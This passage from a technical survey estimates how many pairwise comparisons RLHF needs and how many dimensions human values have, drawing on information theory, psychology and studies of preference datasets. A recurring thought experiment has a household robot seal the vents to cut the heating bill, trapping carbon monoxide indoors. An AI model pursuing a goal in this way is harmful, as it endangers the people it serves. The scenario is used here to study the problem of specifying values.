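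Here p is the chance that the rater picks A, x is the list of differences, and xxᵀ is a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢ times xⱼ. For any direction v of length 1 in the space of weights, the information about w along v is p(1 − p)(v·x)², which is zero when v is at right angles to x. A single comparison therefore gives information only along the direction in which its two answers differ, so the learner has to add up the tables from many different comparisons to cover every direction. The inverse of the total sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of w.

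The √(d/n) rule also follows from this formula. Suppose all attributes vary independently by about one unit, the weight vector has length 1, and a label initially carries about 0.14 bits. The average of p(1 − p) is then about 0.2, so n labels give each weight an information of 0.2n and a variance of 5/n. The squared errors of d weights add up to 5d/n, which makes the overall error about √(5d/n). For 100 dimensions and ε = 0.01, "on the order of a million" labels is therefore about 5 million.

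Real attributes don't vary so evenly. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 close comparisons that all differ by one unit in length, but only four of them also differ by one unit in honesty. The information about the length weight is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500, which gives a standard error of 0.02. The information about the honesty weight is only 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives a standard error of 1. That is as large as many plausible weights, so the developer can hardly tell whether raters care about honesty.

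A weight can also remain unknown when its attribute varies in every pair. If the more accurate answer is always the more confident one by the same amount, the labels can determine the sum of the two weights very precisely, but not each weight. Weights of 3 for accuracy and 0 for confidence fit the labels exactly as well as the reverse, and more labels of the same kind won't show which is right.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, when the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. Two nearly identical answers also put p near 0.5, but x is then close to zero, so the comparison provides almost no information. The most informative comparisons are between answers that differ substantially but appeal to the rater about equally, such as a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one.

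At the other extreme, Ge and colleagues describe a dataset whose comparisons pose no dilemma, because one option in every pair is better on every attribute. A rater who likes all the attributes and never errs will always choose that option, whatever the weights are, so a learner cannot find the weights from any amount of data. If the rater had Bradley–Terry noise, the frequency of mistakes would give some information about the weights.

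Zhu and colleagues' bound allows for this by weighting the error in each direction by how much the comparisons in the dataset vary along it. A small weighted error means that the reward model predicts reward gaps well on pairs like those in the dataset, but it guarantees nothing about an attribute that never varied. Ge and colleagues point out that the reward model's weights themselves converge at the same √(d/n) rate only if even the least-measured direction has a minimum amount of variation. Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four possible answers where, because of poor coverage, choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many labels the learner has. A cautious version of the method, which marks down answers that the data barely cover, avoids this loss.

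Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured coverage in real datasets. They took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections and fitted a linear reward to each sample, using the internal numbers of a frozen open-weight language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as inputs. They tested all four rewards on general-purpose prompts from one of the collections, UltraFeedback, with labels from a strong reward model. The reward trained on UltraFeedback agreed with those labels 82% of the time, and the one trained on SHP agreed 78% of the time. The rewards trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus largely on safety, agreed only 74% and 75% of the time. The comparisons in these two collections covered the differences in the test set much less well. For linear rewards, the measure of coverage used here reduces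 to the amount of variation along the least-measured direction.

Coverage doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy among the four datasets. SHP had the best coverage, but UltraFeedback had the best accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its larger reward gaps. Still, the same number of labels produced quite different results depending on what the pairs contained.

The experiment's results are also encouraging for fitting many dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, so fitting each reward meant estimating 4,096 weights from 10,000 labels. The √(d/n) rule gives a large error for that ratio, 0.64, yet the best reward got 82% of pairs right, probably because the answers varied mainly in far fewer than 4,096 directions. The Stanford course similarly teaches that the relevant d in training on comparisons is the number of directions that the Fisher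 table covers, not the number of parameters in the model.

### How far real datasets go

Wang and colleagues' carefully labelled dataset has roughly 40,000 comparisons, a typical size for open data of that quality. Public voting sites collect more. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models. The site had gathered 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026.

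The largest recent collection seems to be the one built for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. According to Paper Notes' *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the first stage produced about 1 million pairs by combining human checks with language-model labels, and the second reached 26 million by using reward models to filter more pairs. The second stage adds little direct evidence about people because no rater judged those pairs for the project.

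The table converts these sizes into numbers of dimensions. The first column of results uses the counting bound at 0.16 bits per label. The other two columns use the 5d/n rule for random pairs and noisy raters, and assume that all attributes vary equally.

| Comparisons | Most dimensions that counting allows, 0.3% of pairs misranked | Random noisy pairs, 0.3% misranked | Random noisy pairs, 5% misranked |
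|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 960 | 1 | 200 |
| 250,000 | 6,000 | 5 | 1,200 |
| 1 million | 24,000 | 20 | 5,000 |

The number of weights a developer can fix depends far more on the standard of precision than on the size of the dataset. With 250,000 labels, a developer could fix more than a thousand weights to the looser standard but only about five to the stricter one. The looser standard is more reasonable than it may sound, because the misranked 5% are nearly all close calls. Their average reward gap is about 0.1 points, and at that gap raters would pick the better answer only 52% of the time.

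So counting alone doesn't rule out using comparisons to fix thousands of value dimensions, and neither does ordinary statistics if some mistakes on close calls are acceptable. Someone who thinks comparisons are hopelessly insufficient has to dispute the simple model instead.

### What could rescue the argument

The earlier total of 660 bits assumes that the learner already knows the relevant attributes, but it may not. Suppose it has a dictionary of a million concepts, and human values involve 100 of them. Picking out the right 100 takes about 1,470 bits, or 15 per attribute, which more than triples the total but leaves it small. A learner with no such dictionary would need much more information, because it would have to work out from votes alone what honesty is.

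Values also may not be weighted sums. For many people, no amount of clarity makes up for a dangerous instruction in a medical answer. A weighted sum can't express this if clarity has no upper limit, because enough clarity would eventually outweigh the danger. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how people turn scores on several criteria into an overall judgement. They prove that for some preferences, every linear model predicts about as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor, even though the overall judgement never falls when a criterion improves. Adding interactions between criteria doesn't always fix this. A linear fit can also reverse the relative importance of two criteria if the data contain too few examples of some combinations.

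People don't always seem to choose by weighted sums. Kitch and Shah cite interviews by Keswani and colleagues (2025) in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules to decide which patients should get a donated kidney. Collecting more data doesn't correct a model that has the wrong form. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the fitted model's probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average after 131,072 comparisons when no single score could explain the choices, compared with 2.8 points when the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model.

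Non-linearity can require far more comparisons. If every pair of 1,000 attributes can interact, there are about 500,000 weights to find instead of 1,000. The counting bound is then 3.3 million bits, or 21 million labels at 0.16 bits each, which is more than any of the human datasets above contains. If a person could assign a separate value to every combination of just 30 yes/no attributes, there would be about a billion values to learn.

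But it is much easier to show that values are non-linear than to show that they are non-linear in half a million independent ways. A threshold adds one number per attribute, which takes a few bits to specify. Kitch and Shah's test on Tripadvisor hotel ratings suggests that the practical loss from a linear fit can be modest. Their more flexible method cut the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% compared with a linear fit, but the gain was small compared with the noise in the ratings.

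Rare situations are a more practical problem. If an attribute matters in one pair out of 10,000, a million labels on randomly chosen pairs include only about 100 where it matters, enough to estimate its weight with a standard error of about 0.2. The same labels can cover many rare attributes at once, and developers can deliberately collect more of the relevant pairs, but only for situations they have thought of.

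The last assumption is that all raters share the same weights. If a thousand groups each need their own 100 weights, there are 100,000 weights to find, and the information required rises from 660 bits to 660,000. Kitch and Shah estimate the effect of such differences on paper review for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, then gave an overall score. Under a simplified model of the process, nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if all reviewers had combined those scores in the same way.

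Even learning only the average preference is harder when people differ. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that two populations can look identical in the data although their average preferences point in opposite directions. For example, a tenth of the people in one town might pick chatbot A over B 99% of the time, while everyone else picks A about 44.6% of the time. Half of all votes go to A, but under Bradley–Terry the average reward gap is 0.26 points in A's favour, because that tenth prefers A so strongly. In a second town with the roles of A and B reversed, half of the votes still go to A, but the average gap favours B.

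If each person votes only once, the votes can't distinguish the towns, however many people vote. In this example, two votes per person aren't enough either, but three are. In general, k votes per person reveal only the first k moments of the distribution of choice probabilities, meaning its average, its spread and so on up to the k-th. The proof constructs populations that share these k moments but differ in the sign of their average preference. In principle, developers need few repeats, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the precision. But they have to ask the same people about the same options more than once, and most preference datasets don't include such repeats.

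### The Alignment Trilemma

A position paper from November 2025 combines several of these complications into a stronger claim. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no RLHF system can have three properties together: it can't represent a diverse population accurately, withstand unusual or hostile conditions, and keep the data and computation manageable. They call this the Alignment Trilemma. According to them, accurate representation and robustness together require a number of operations that grows in proportion to

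$$\frac{2^{D}}{\varepsilon^2 n\,\delta},$$

where D is the number of dimensions of context, ε is the error in representing the population and δ is the accepted chance of failure. At D = 50 the numerator is about 10¹⁵. If this were right, adding dimensions would multiply the cost, whereas in the counting bound it only adds to it.

The paper says it proves this bound, but it contains no derivation. Its limitations section describes the results as "complexity sketches" based on worst-case reasoning. If n in the formula is the size of the population, as it is elsewhere in the paper, larger populations make the task easier, which is the opposite of what Sahoo and colleagues argue.

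A term like 2^D makes sense if every combination of D yes/no features of a situation may need its own treatment, and the paper does refer to "2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts". This assumes that what a system learns in one context is no help in any other. If what it learns carries over completely, as in a weighted sum, 50 attributes take about 330 bits. Human values presumably lie between these extremes, but the paper gives no evidence about where.

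The paper's conclusion also needs a stricter definition of accurate representation than the one it uses. A policy counts as representative if the learned estimate of its value is within ε of the population's average. A random sample of 10,000 people can estimate one such average with a standard error of 0.01, on a scale where people typically differ by one point, and the sample needn't be larger for eight billion people than for a million. Diversity is therefore not the obstacle under this definition. The definition also allows a large majority to outweigh a minority, which is one of the failures the paper tries to explain.

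Sahoo and colleagues estimate that current practice uses 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, well below the open datasets described above, and that 10 to 100 million are needed. They also suggest that a core of human rights might involve about 30 values and the full range of cultural preferences about a million, but they give no source for either number. Under the counting bound, if each label carries 0.16 bits, 30 values would take at least 1,200 labels and a million would take at least 42 million. The larger figure is far beyond the human datasets of 2026, but it comes from the assumption of a million values, not from exponential growth.

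## How many dimensions do human values have?

Published estimates of the complexity of human values range from two dimensions to a trillion bytes. They differ so widely because they measure different things.

Suppose someone tells a household robot to cut the heating bill. It could seal every window and vent, trapping the boiler's fumes, including carbon monoxide, indoors. Nearly everyone would object, but hardly anyone would think to mention this in advance, and a rater may never see two answers that differ in this respect. An account of human values that leaves out safe indoor air is incomplete, so this example is a useful check on each estimate.

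### The complexity-of-value thesis

In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no short program specifies what people want. His thesis concerns an AI whose programmers must fully specify its goals in advance, so it can't learn more by observing people or asking them. He thinks such goals would have to contain a lot of information. RLHF is consistent with this because it gets the information from raters instead of programmers.

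The argument starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. Many of these don't seem to reduce to one another. For instance, freedom often makes people happier, but a very powerful AI optimizing only for happiness could keep brains in constant bliss without giving anyone freedom.

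Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into three claims. The first is that values consist of many independent facts. Someone who tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI may have to rule out a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living among simulated friends. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones didn't imply.

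The second claim is that no simple principle generates all these facts. Past attempts to find one, such as Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, have failed. This is better evidence than Yudkowsky's point that fewer than one in 10²³ strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. His statistic is weak evidence about values because it applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not random. Ordinary English text isn't random either, and it compresses well.

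The third claim, fragility, is that a specification with a small part missing may lose most of what people care about.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explains why people underestimate the length of the list. In the essay, a machine can bring about any outcome its user defines. The user wants to get their mother out of a burning building and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The request seemed safe because people don't consider plans they would strongly reject. Nobody tells the robot to leave the vents open for the same reason.

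In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay concerns how much information an AI's own goals must contain, and that he never meant it to show that AI would struggle to understand or predict human values. A robot might correctly predict that the family will object to the fumes and still have goals under which the objection doesn't matter.

### Long descriptions and many dimensions

The thesis measures information by Kolmogorov complexity. The bits in earlier sections measured how much an answer reduces uncertainty on average, which requires a probability for each possible answer. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* asks how that approach could measure the information in one particular book. Kolmogorov complexity avoids the difficulty by using the length of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops:

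$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here x is the object written as a string, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits and U is the computer or language that runs it. A short program can print "01" a million times, so that string has low complexity. Printing the results of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program of about a million bits, because the results contain no pattern that would allow a shorter one.

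The answer depends partly on the language used to describe the values. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the shortest programs for a string in LISP and Python differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant is the same for every string, so it hardly matters for very long strings. But *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that it can be arbitrarily large and can dominate the result for short strings. No program can calculate the complexity of every string, so a working description of human values would give an upper limit on their complexity, but nobody could be sure that it was the shortest description.

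Values that take a long description don't necessarily have many dimensions. Someone who judges pictures only by how many cats they contain has a single value dimension, but a program that counts cats is very long, and nobody has managed to write a good one by hand. Yudkowsky thinks worthwhile happiness is at least as hard to define.

Human values could have many dimensions and still have a short description. In the forum discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts. Someone trying to recover that function from comparisons between positions would have to estimate thousands of weights. But the rules of chess fit on a few pages, and with enough computing power a programmer could use them to build an equally good function.

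The commenter suggests that human values are likewise implementation details that serve a simpler goal. Another participant objects that if Deep Blue had loved each of the 8,000 parts for its own sake, throwing them away would have been a disaster from its point of view, however well the replacement played. The first commenter has a point about the air supply, since people mostly want clean air to live and be healthy. It is harder to say what simpler goal friendship or beauty would serve.

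### What psychologists count

Psychologists usually arrive at much smaller numbers, from two to about twenty. Many of these come from factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that explain why people's answers to different questions go together. The standard model is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_{j1}f_{i1} + \dots + \lambda_{jk}f_{ik} + e_{ij}.$$

Person i's answer to question j is the average answer μ_j, plus the effects of that person's positions f on k factors, plus an error. The loadings λ measure how strongly each factor affects the answer to each question. A survey with 36 questions has 630 correlations between pairs of questions, and researchers look for a small number of factors that reproduces them well.

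Factor analysis counts the ways in which people differ. Whatever they have in common goes into the averages, which don't affect the correlations. If a survey asked how important it is that a robot doesn't fill the house with fumes, nearly everyone would choose the top of the scale. The answers would hardly vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything, and the question would add nothing to k.

The most widely used theory of values is Shalom Schwartz's. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Schwartz and Bilsky started from a 1970s survey in which people ranked 18 life goals and, separately, 18 ways of behaving. They then mapped the values, placing them closer together the more positively they correlated. The values formed a circle, with similar ones side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

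*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that researchers can divide this circle into any number of values. The classic version has 10, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and a later version has 19. The values in either version are not independent dimensions, because someone who cares a lot about one value tends to care about its neighbours too. *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values* notes that an earlier version of the 10-value list also included spirituality, which researchers dropped because its meaning varied between cultures.

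Moral foundations theory began with five areas of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers derived the list from a theory about recurring problems in human evolution, then tested it with questionnaires. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* describes a 30-question version that asks, for example, how far people agree that nobody should do disgusting things, even if no one is harmed. A newer questionnaire, used in *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, has six foundations because it separates equality from proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. Other researchers have proposed adding liberty, honour and ownership, according to *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*. Other theories have fewer factors, and *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations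 Sacredness Scale* sets out to compare the five-factor model with models of one, two and three factors.

The smallest common count is two dimensions, agency (getting ahead in life) and communion (getting along with others). Psychologists often measure them with lists of words. In *Agency and Communion From the Perspective of Self Versus Others*, participants rated the importance of six agentic traits, such as "efficient" and "assertive", and six communal ones, such as "warm" and "generous".

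The dimensions a study finds depend on its choice of words and level of detail. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 1,808 people in Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States. Models with two and four factors both fitted well. The four-factor model split agency into assertiveness and competence, and communion into warmth and morality. *Navigating Motivation* discusses why some studies find agency and communion independent while others find them opposed. One possible reason is that researchers sometimes choose the words that separate the two most clearly.

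These counts are still useful to a developer who wants to serve different groups of people. In the previous section, a thousand groups with 100 separate weights each required about 660,000 bits. If the groups instead share a common set of weights and differ along only ten directions, the common weights take about 660 bits, the ten directions take 6,600, and the positions of all the groups along them take 66,000. The total is about 74,000 bits, roughly a ninth as many. But the common weights still have to include one for the air supply, and we can't tell from the surveys how many others like it there are.

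### The size of the genome

The human genome offers a way to limit the total, because its size is known. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, which comes to 6.2 billion bits or 775 megabytes. The forum post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate people from their genomes and study what they want. In symbols,

$$K(\text{values}) \le K(\text{genomes}) + K(\text{environment}) + K(\text{simulator}) + c,$$

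where c is a small allowance for joining the parts together. The post also includes the genomes of enough crops to feed the simulated people, along with some facts about biochemistry and the climate, and arrives at around 10 gigabytes. It suggests that this could be 10 or 100 times too high, because much of our DNA probably has little effect on values.

The limit has little practical use because the computer would have to simulate whole societies, down to their atoms or at least their molecules, for long enough to study them. The simulator term also implicitly includes a procedure for working out what the simulated people value, and nobody knows how to write one.

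With unlimited computing power, the limit could be lower still. One reply to *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out that simple physical laws produced both human brains and everything they learn from, so a few bits might be enough. Yudkowsky accepts that a tiny program might find human values by rerunning evolution billions of times until something like humanity appeared. The complexity-of-value thesis excludes such programs because they would need unrealistic amounts of computation and would create and discard huge numbers of thinking beings.

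The genome also leaves out culture, and the 10-gigabyte limit covers only values that don't depend on history or social context. In the discussion of *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, the speaker agrees that human values are complex but thinks relatively simple inherited mechanisms generate them from experience. On this view, an AI with those mechanisms and similar experience could, in principle, reconstruct the values. One commenter objects that Stone Age and modern people have different values, so genes can't fully explain them. Another doubts that anyone can tell which genes matter. Even those that build the thyroid could matter, because thyroid disorders affect people's moods and so the values they express.

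*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* therefore gives a second estimate, for the size of a description that a realistic AI could use. The low end is about 100 megabytes, the post's rough estimate of what a parent or a zookeeper needs to learn. The high end is a terabyte, or a hundred illustrated textbooks on each of a hundred subjects. Even the low end is 800 million bits, more than 2,000 times what a million labels would supply at 0.36 bits each.

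Those books contain mostly facts, however. The robot has to know that blocked vents can cause carbon monoxide poisoning, but it can learn this from a manual without asking a rater. The part that concerns values is much shorter. People want to stay alive, and they accept some risk for comfort, as they do when they light candles or cook on gas. The post itself suggests replacing much of the text with a list of trusted books, plus a way for the AI to connect their contents to its own concepts.

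### The narrow-signal argument

Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution must have given human values a compact core. Evolution proceeds by small genetic changes, which can usefully adjust behaviour only if motivation passes through a few simple channels, such as one that makes sweet food pleasant. Zarncke thinks a system learning human values has to find those channels. Squeezing many concerns through a few channels also loses detail, which would explain why people's values are often inconsistent.

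The forum post *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* supports the idea that the inherited machinery behind human values is fairly simple. The genome could wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina, because those cells develop in predictable places. It can't do the same for a concept that each brain learns for itself, because the concept's location in the brain isn't predictable.

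Zarncke is confident about the direction of the argument but not about the numbers, and doesn't claim to know what the channels are. Zarncke mentions that the part of the brainstem that steers behaviour might take thousands of lines of pseudocode (informal program text) to describe. A computer would need 640,000 bits to store two thousand lines of 40 characters each, and a million noisy labels would supply fewer bits than that.

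The post also proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a learner's predictions should improve quickly for about 150 comparisons and more slowly after that. But the 5d/n rule from the previous section implies that a learner with ten weights would still get about 18% of pairs wrong after 150 comparisons, and that its error would continue to fall smoothly, so a clear bend in the curve might be hard to find.

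A more basic objection is that a simple signal can produce complicated values. As one reply points out, an AI with a simple training objective can learn very complicated things from complicated data, and the same could be true of a child. Effective learning methods also tend to favour simple solutions, so the genetic bottleneck may not be what keeps values manageable.

A narrow channel can still carry a lot of information over time. A signal of one bit per second, for 16 waking hours a day, could deliver up to 420 million bits to a person by the age of 20. Each preference comparison also carries little information, but a developer can collect a lot of them.

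People's fear of carbon monoxide shows how much of a value can come from learning. A buildup of carbon dioxide in the blood gives people a desperate urge to breathe, but carbon monoxide doesn't. People fear it because they have learned what it does, and they connect that knowledge to an older wish to stay alive. This fits the view in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that values are mainly concepts people learn through language, which then become tied to simpler reward signals. The essay is explicitly speculative and includes a warning that many of its details are probably wrong. If the general picture is right, a learner that found only the inherited signals would miss the fear of carbon monoxide and would let a robot seal the vents that keep the gas from building up.

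### Why there is no single number

The number of dimensions depends first on how the learner represents the world. A learner that has a concept of health and knows some chemistry may need no separate weight for protecting the air supply, while one that has only a list of household actions needs separate entries for blocking vents, running a generator indoors, and so on. A comment on *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggests measuring how much more a system needs to be told once it has a snapshot of the internet, and predicts that this is much less than it would need without one. The count for a language model therefore depends on what it learned in pretraining.

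The number of dimensions also depends on the situations the system will face. A chatbot that only writes poems doesn't need to know how people weigh heating bills against ventilation, but a robot that runs a house does. A system that designs new kinds of buildings may face choices that nobody has considered yet.

The number of dimensions also depends on the precision required. Suppose one person's most important attribute has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A developer who ignores weights below 0.1 counts ten dimensions for that person, and one who ignores weights below 0.01 counts a hundred.

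The precision needed depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about fragility. In one example in *Complexity of value*, an AI has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life and produces nothing of value, because the missing part was the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy it. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggests that not every part is so important. On an aircraft, a fault in some systems can kill everyone on board, but most faults in the seats, galley or lighting can't.

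The post also describes a hypothetical case in which people raise the children of an extinct alien species, using the books and recordings it left behind. According to the post, they could probably manage without understanding alien values perfectly, partly because the children would complain when something was wrong. Complaints would soon reveal an unreasonable bedtime, but they are less reliable for detecting carbon monoxide, which has no smell and can make people too drowsy to complain.

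## How many dimensions do preference datasets contain?

Some researchers have looked for value dimensions in the comparisons themselves and report finding five written principles, 21 categories of preference, 32 features or about 100 components. If human values had so few dimensions, even 40,000 comparisons could be enough to estimate all the weights to the looser standard used earlier. But most of these methods drop attributes that rarely come up.

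### Predicting choices from 32 features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven datasets without deciding beforehand which attributes to look for. They converted the two answers in each pair, A and B, into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted B's embedding from A's. People can't interpret the individual numbers, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few features from a short list. The list has 32 features per dataset, and a typical pair uses about four. The network is trained to reconstruct the 1,536 numbers from those few values, so it learns the most common ways in which answers differ. A feature is positive if A has more of the attribute and negative if B does.

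GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass this test, and 18 of them are clearly different from one another.

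Nothing up to this point uses the raters' choices. In the last step, the researchers estimate how much each feature affects them:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and the fit determines α, β_j and γ. Including length prevents a feature from getting credit just because long answers tend to have it.

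Movva and colleagues also predict choices from all the features together and compare the result with a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model. They measure success by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives A a better chance in a random pair where the rater chose A than in a random pair where the rater chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Over the five datasets in the table, the features average 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

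| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The shares in the last column average 67%, which is the paper's main result. The share is smaller when measured in bits, because information grows roughly with the square of a small advantage over guessing. If a model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each outcome, the reward model's AUC of 0.766 corresponds to about 0.17 bits per label, and the features' AUC of 0.672 to about 0.07. By this rough calculation, the features capture about two fifths of the information that the reward model does.

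The researchers also checked the features against raters' written reasons for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. A language model judged that at least one of the pair's four active features matched the rater's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The judge seems to have accepted fairly loose matches, given the 33.3% rate for inactive features. But the method did not use the written reasons, so the difference is good evidence that the features reflect things raters noticed. However, a feature can predict choices without causing them, because of the ambiguity that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe.

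### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A preference is measurable if the two answers in a pair sometimes differ in the relevant attribute. It is expressed if the attribute also predicts which answer raters choose. If both answers in every pair are secular, the dataset can't show whether anyone would have preferred a religious one.

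How developers generate the answers largely determines which preferences a dataset can measure. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with topics such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told a single model to write several answers representing diverse values. Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

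Expressed preferences often conflict between datasets. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets and so train one reward model on contradictory labels.

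A single feature can have a large effect on a reward model. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model after reversing the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The reversal raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) and hardly changed performance on other tests.

Some expressed preferences may be poor evidence of anyone's values. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues think raters disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise answers that emphasise sustainability, even when it is relevant.

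The distinction also helps in interpreting the count of about 100 components. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start with 550,000 comparisons, with labels partly from people and partly from GPT models. They represent each answer by the internal numbers of a reward model, 2,048 of them in the smaller of their two main models. For each comparison they calculate z, the numbers for the chosen answer minus those for the rejected one. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which z varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of

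$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}],$$

the average of the same kind of table that gives the Fisher information of a comparison.

Each direction, or component, can serve as a reward by itself, so Luo and colleagues call the collection Decomposed Reward Models. One component picks the answer that better fits a preference for humour 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. Most of the strong components are among the first 40. The researchers then combine 100 components, using five labelled examples of each attribute to set the weights. This raises average accuracy over five attributes from 71.4% to 90.0%, and using more than 100 components doesn't improve it further.

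But the components mostly describe how answers differ rather than what raters value. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged. The raters' choices can therefore affect the components only through the average of z, which the method subtracts first, and through the labels used earlier to train the reward model.

A mix of 100 random directions, weighted using the same five examples, also does surprisingly well, reaching 84.8%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the five examples and from having many directions to choose among. The principal components also contribute. When Luo and colleagues replaced the reward model with an ordinary chat model, the components reached 79.6%, compared with 63.0% for random directions.

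### What does it mean to cover 89% of preferences?

The figure of 21 categories comes from *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025). The researchers started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single exchange and didn't end in a tie. For each one, they showed GPT-4o both answers, told it which had won and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct preference names. GPT-4o then merged similar names into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations.

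The most common category is clarity, which GPT-4o gave as a reason for 48% of the choices. Thoroughness follows with 39%, accuracy with 29% and conciseness with 15%. Most choices have two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

According to the abstract, the 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". A figure caption describes them as covering over 89% of the dataset, and the methods section says they represent over 89% of the 4,469 named preferences. These claims differ, and the last fits the procedure best because the procedure doesn't compare one person's choices with another's. Counting named preferences also gives a preference that appeared once in GPT-4o's output the same weight as one that appeared thousands of times.

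None of these is a share of variance explained, which is what factor analysis reports. Suppose a rater picks a long, well-organised answer over a short one. GPT-4o may attribute the choice to thoroughness. If the rater had picked the short answer, GPT-4o might have attributed the choice to conciseness, which is also on the list. The categories would cover either choice without helping to predict it. A test of prediction would score both answers for thoroughness and conciseness without using the rater's choice, then check how well the scores predict that choice. Movva and colleagues' AUC comes from a test of this kind.

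Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to check GPT-4o's reasons for 20 comparisons each. They saw which answer had won and chose among five possible reasons and "other reason(s)". They chose GPT-4o's reason for that comparison more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of people's real preferences. But the raters who made the original choices took no part, and the options included a detailed reason written for that particular pair, so the result shows that GPT-4o's explanations are plausible but doesn't show that 21 general categories are enough.

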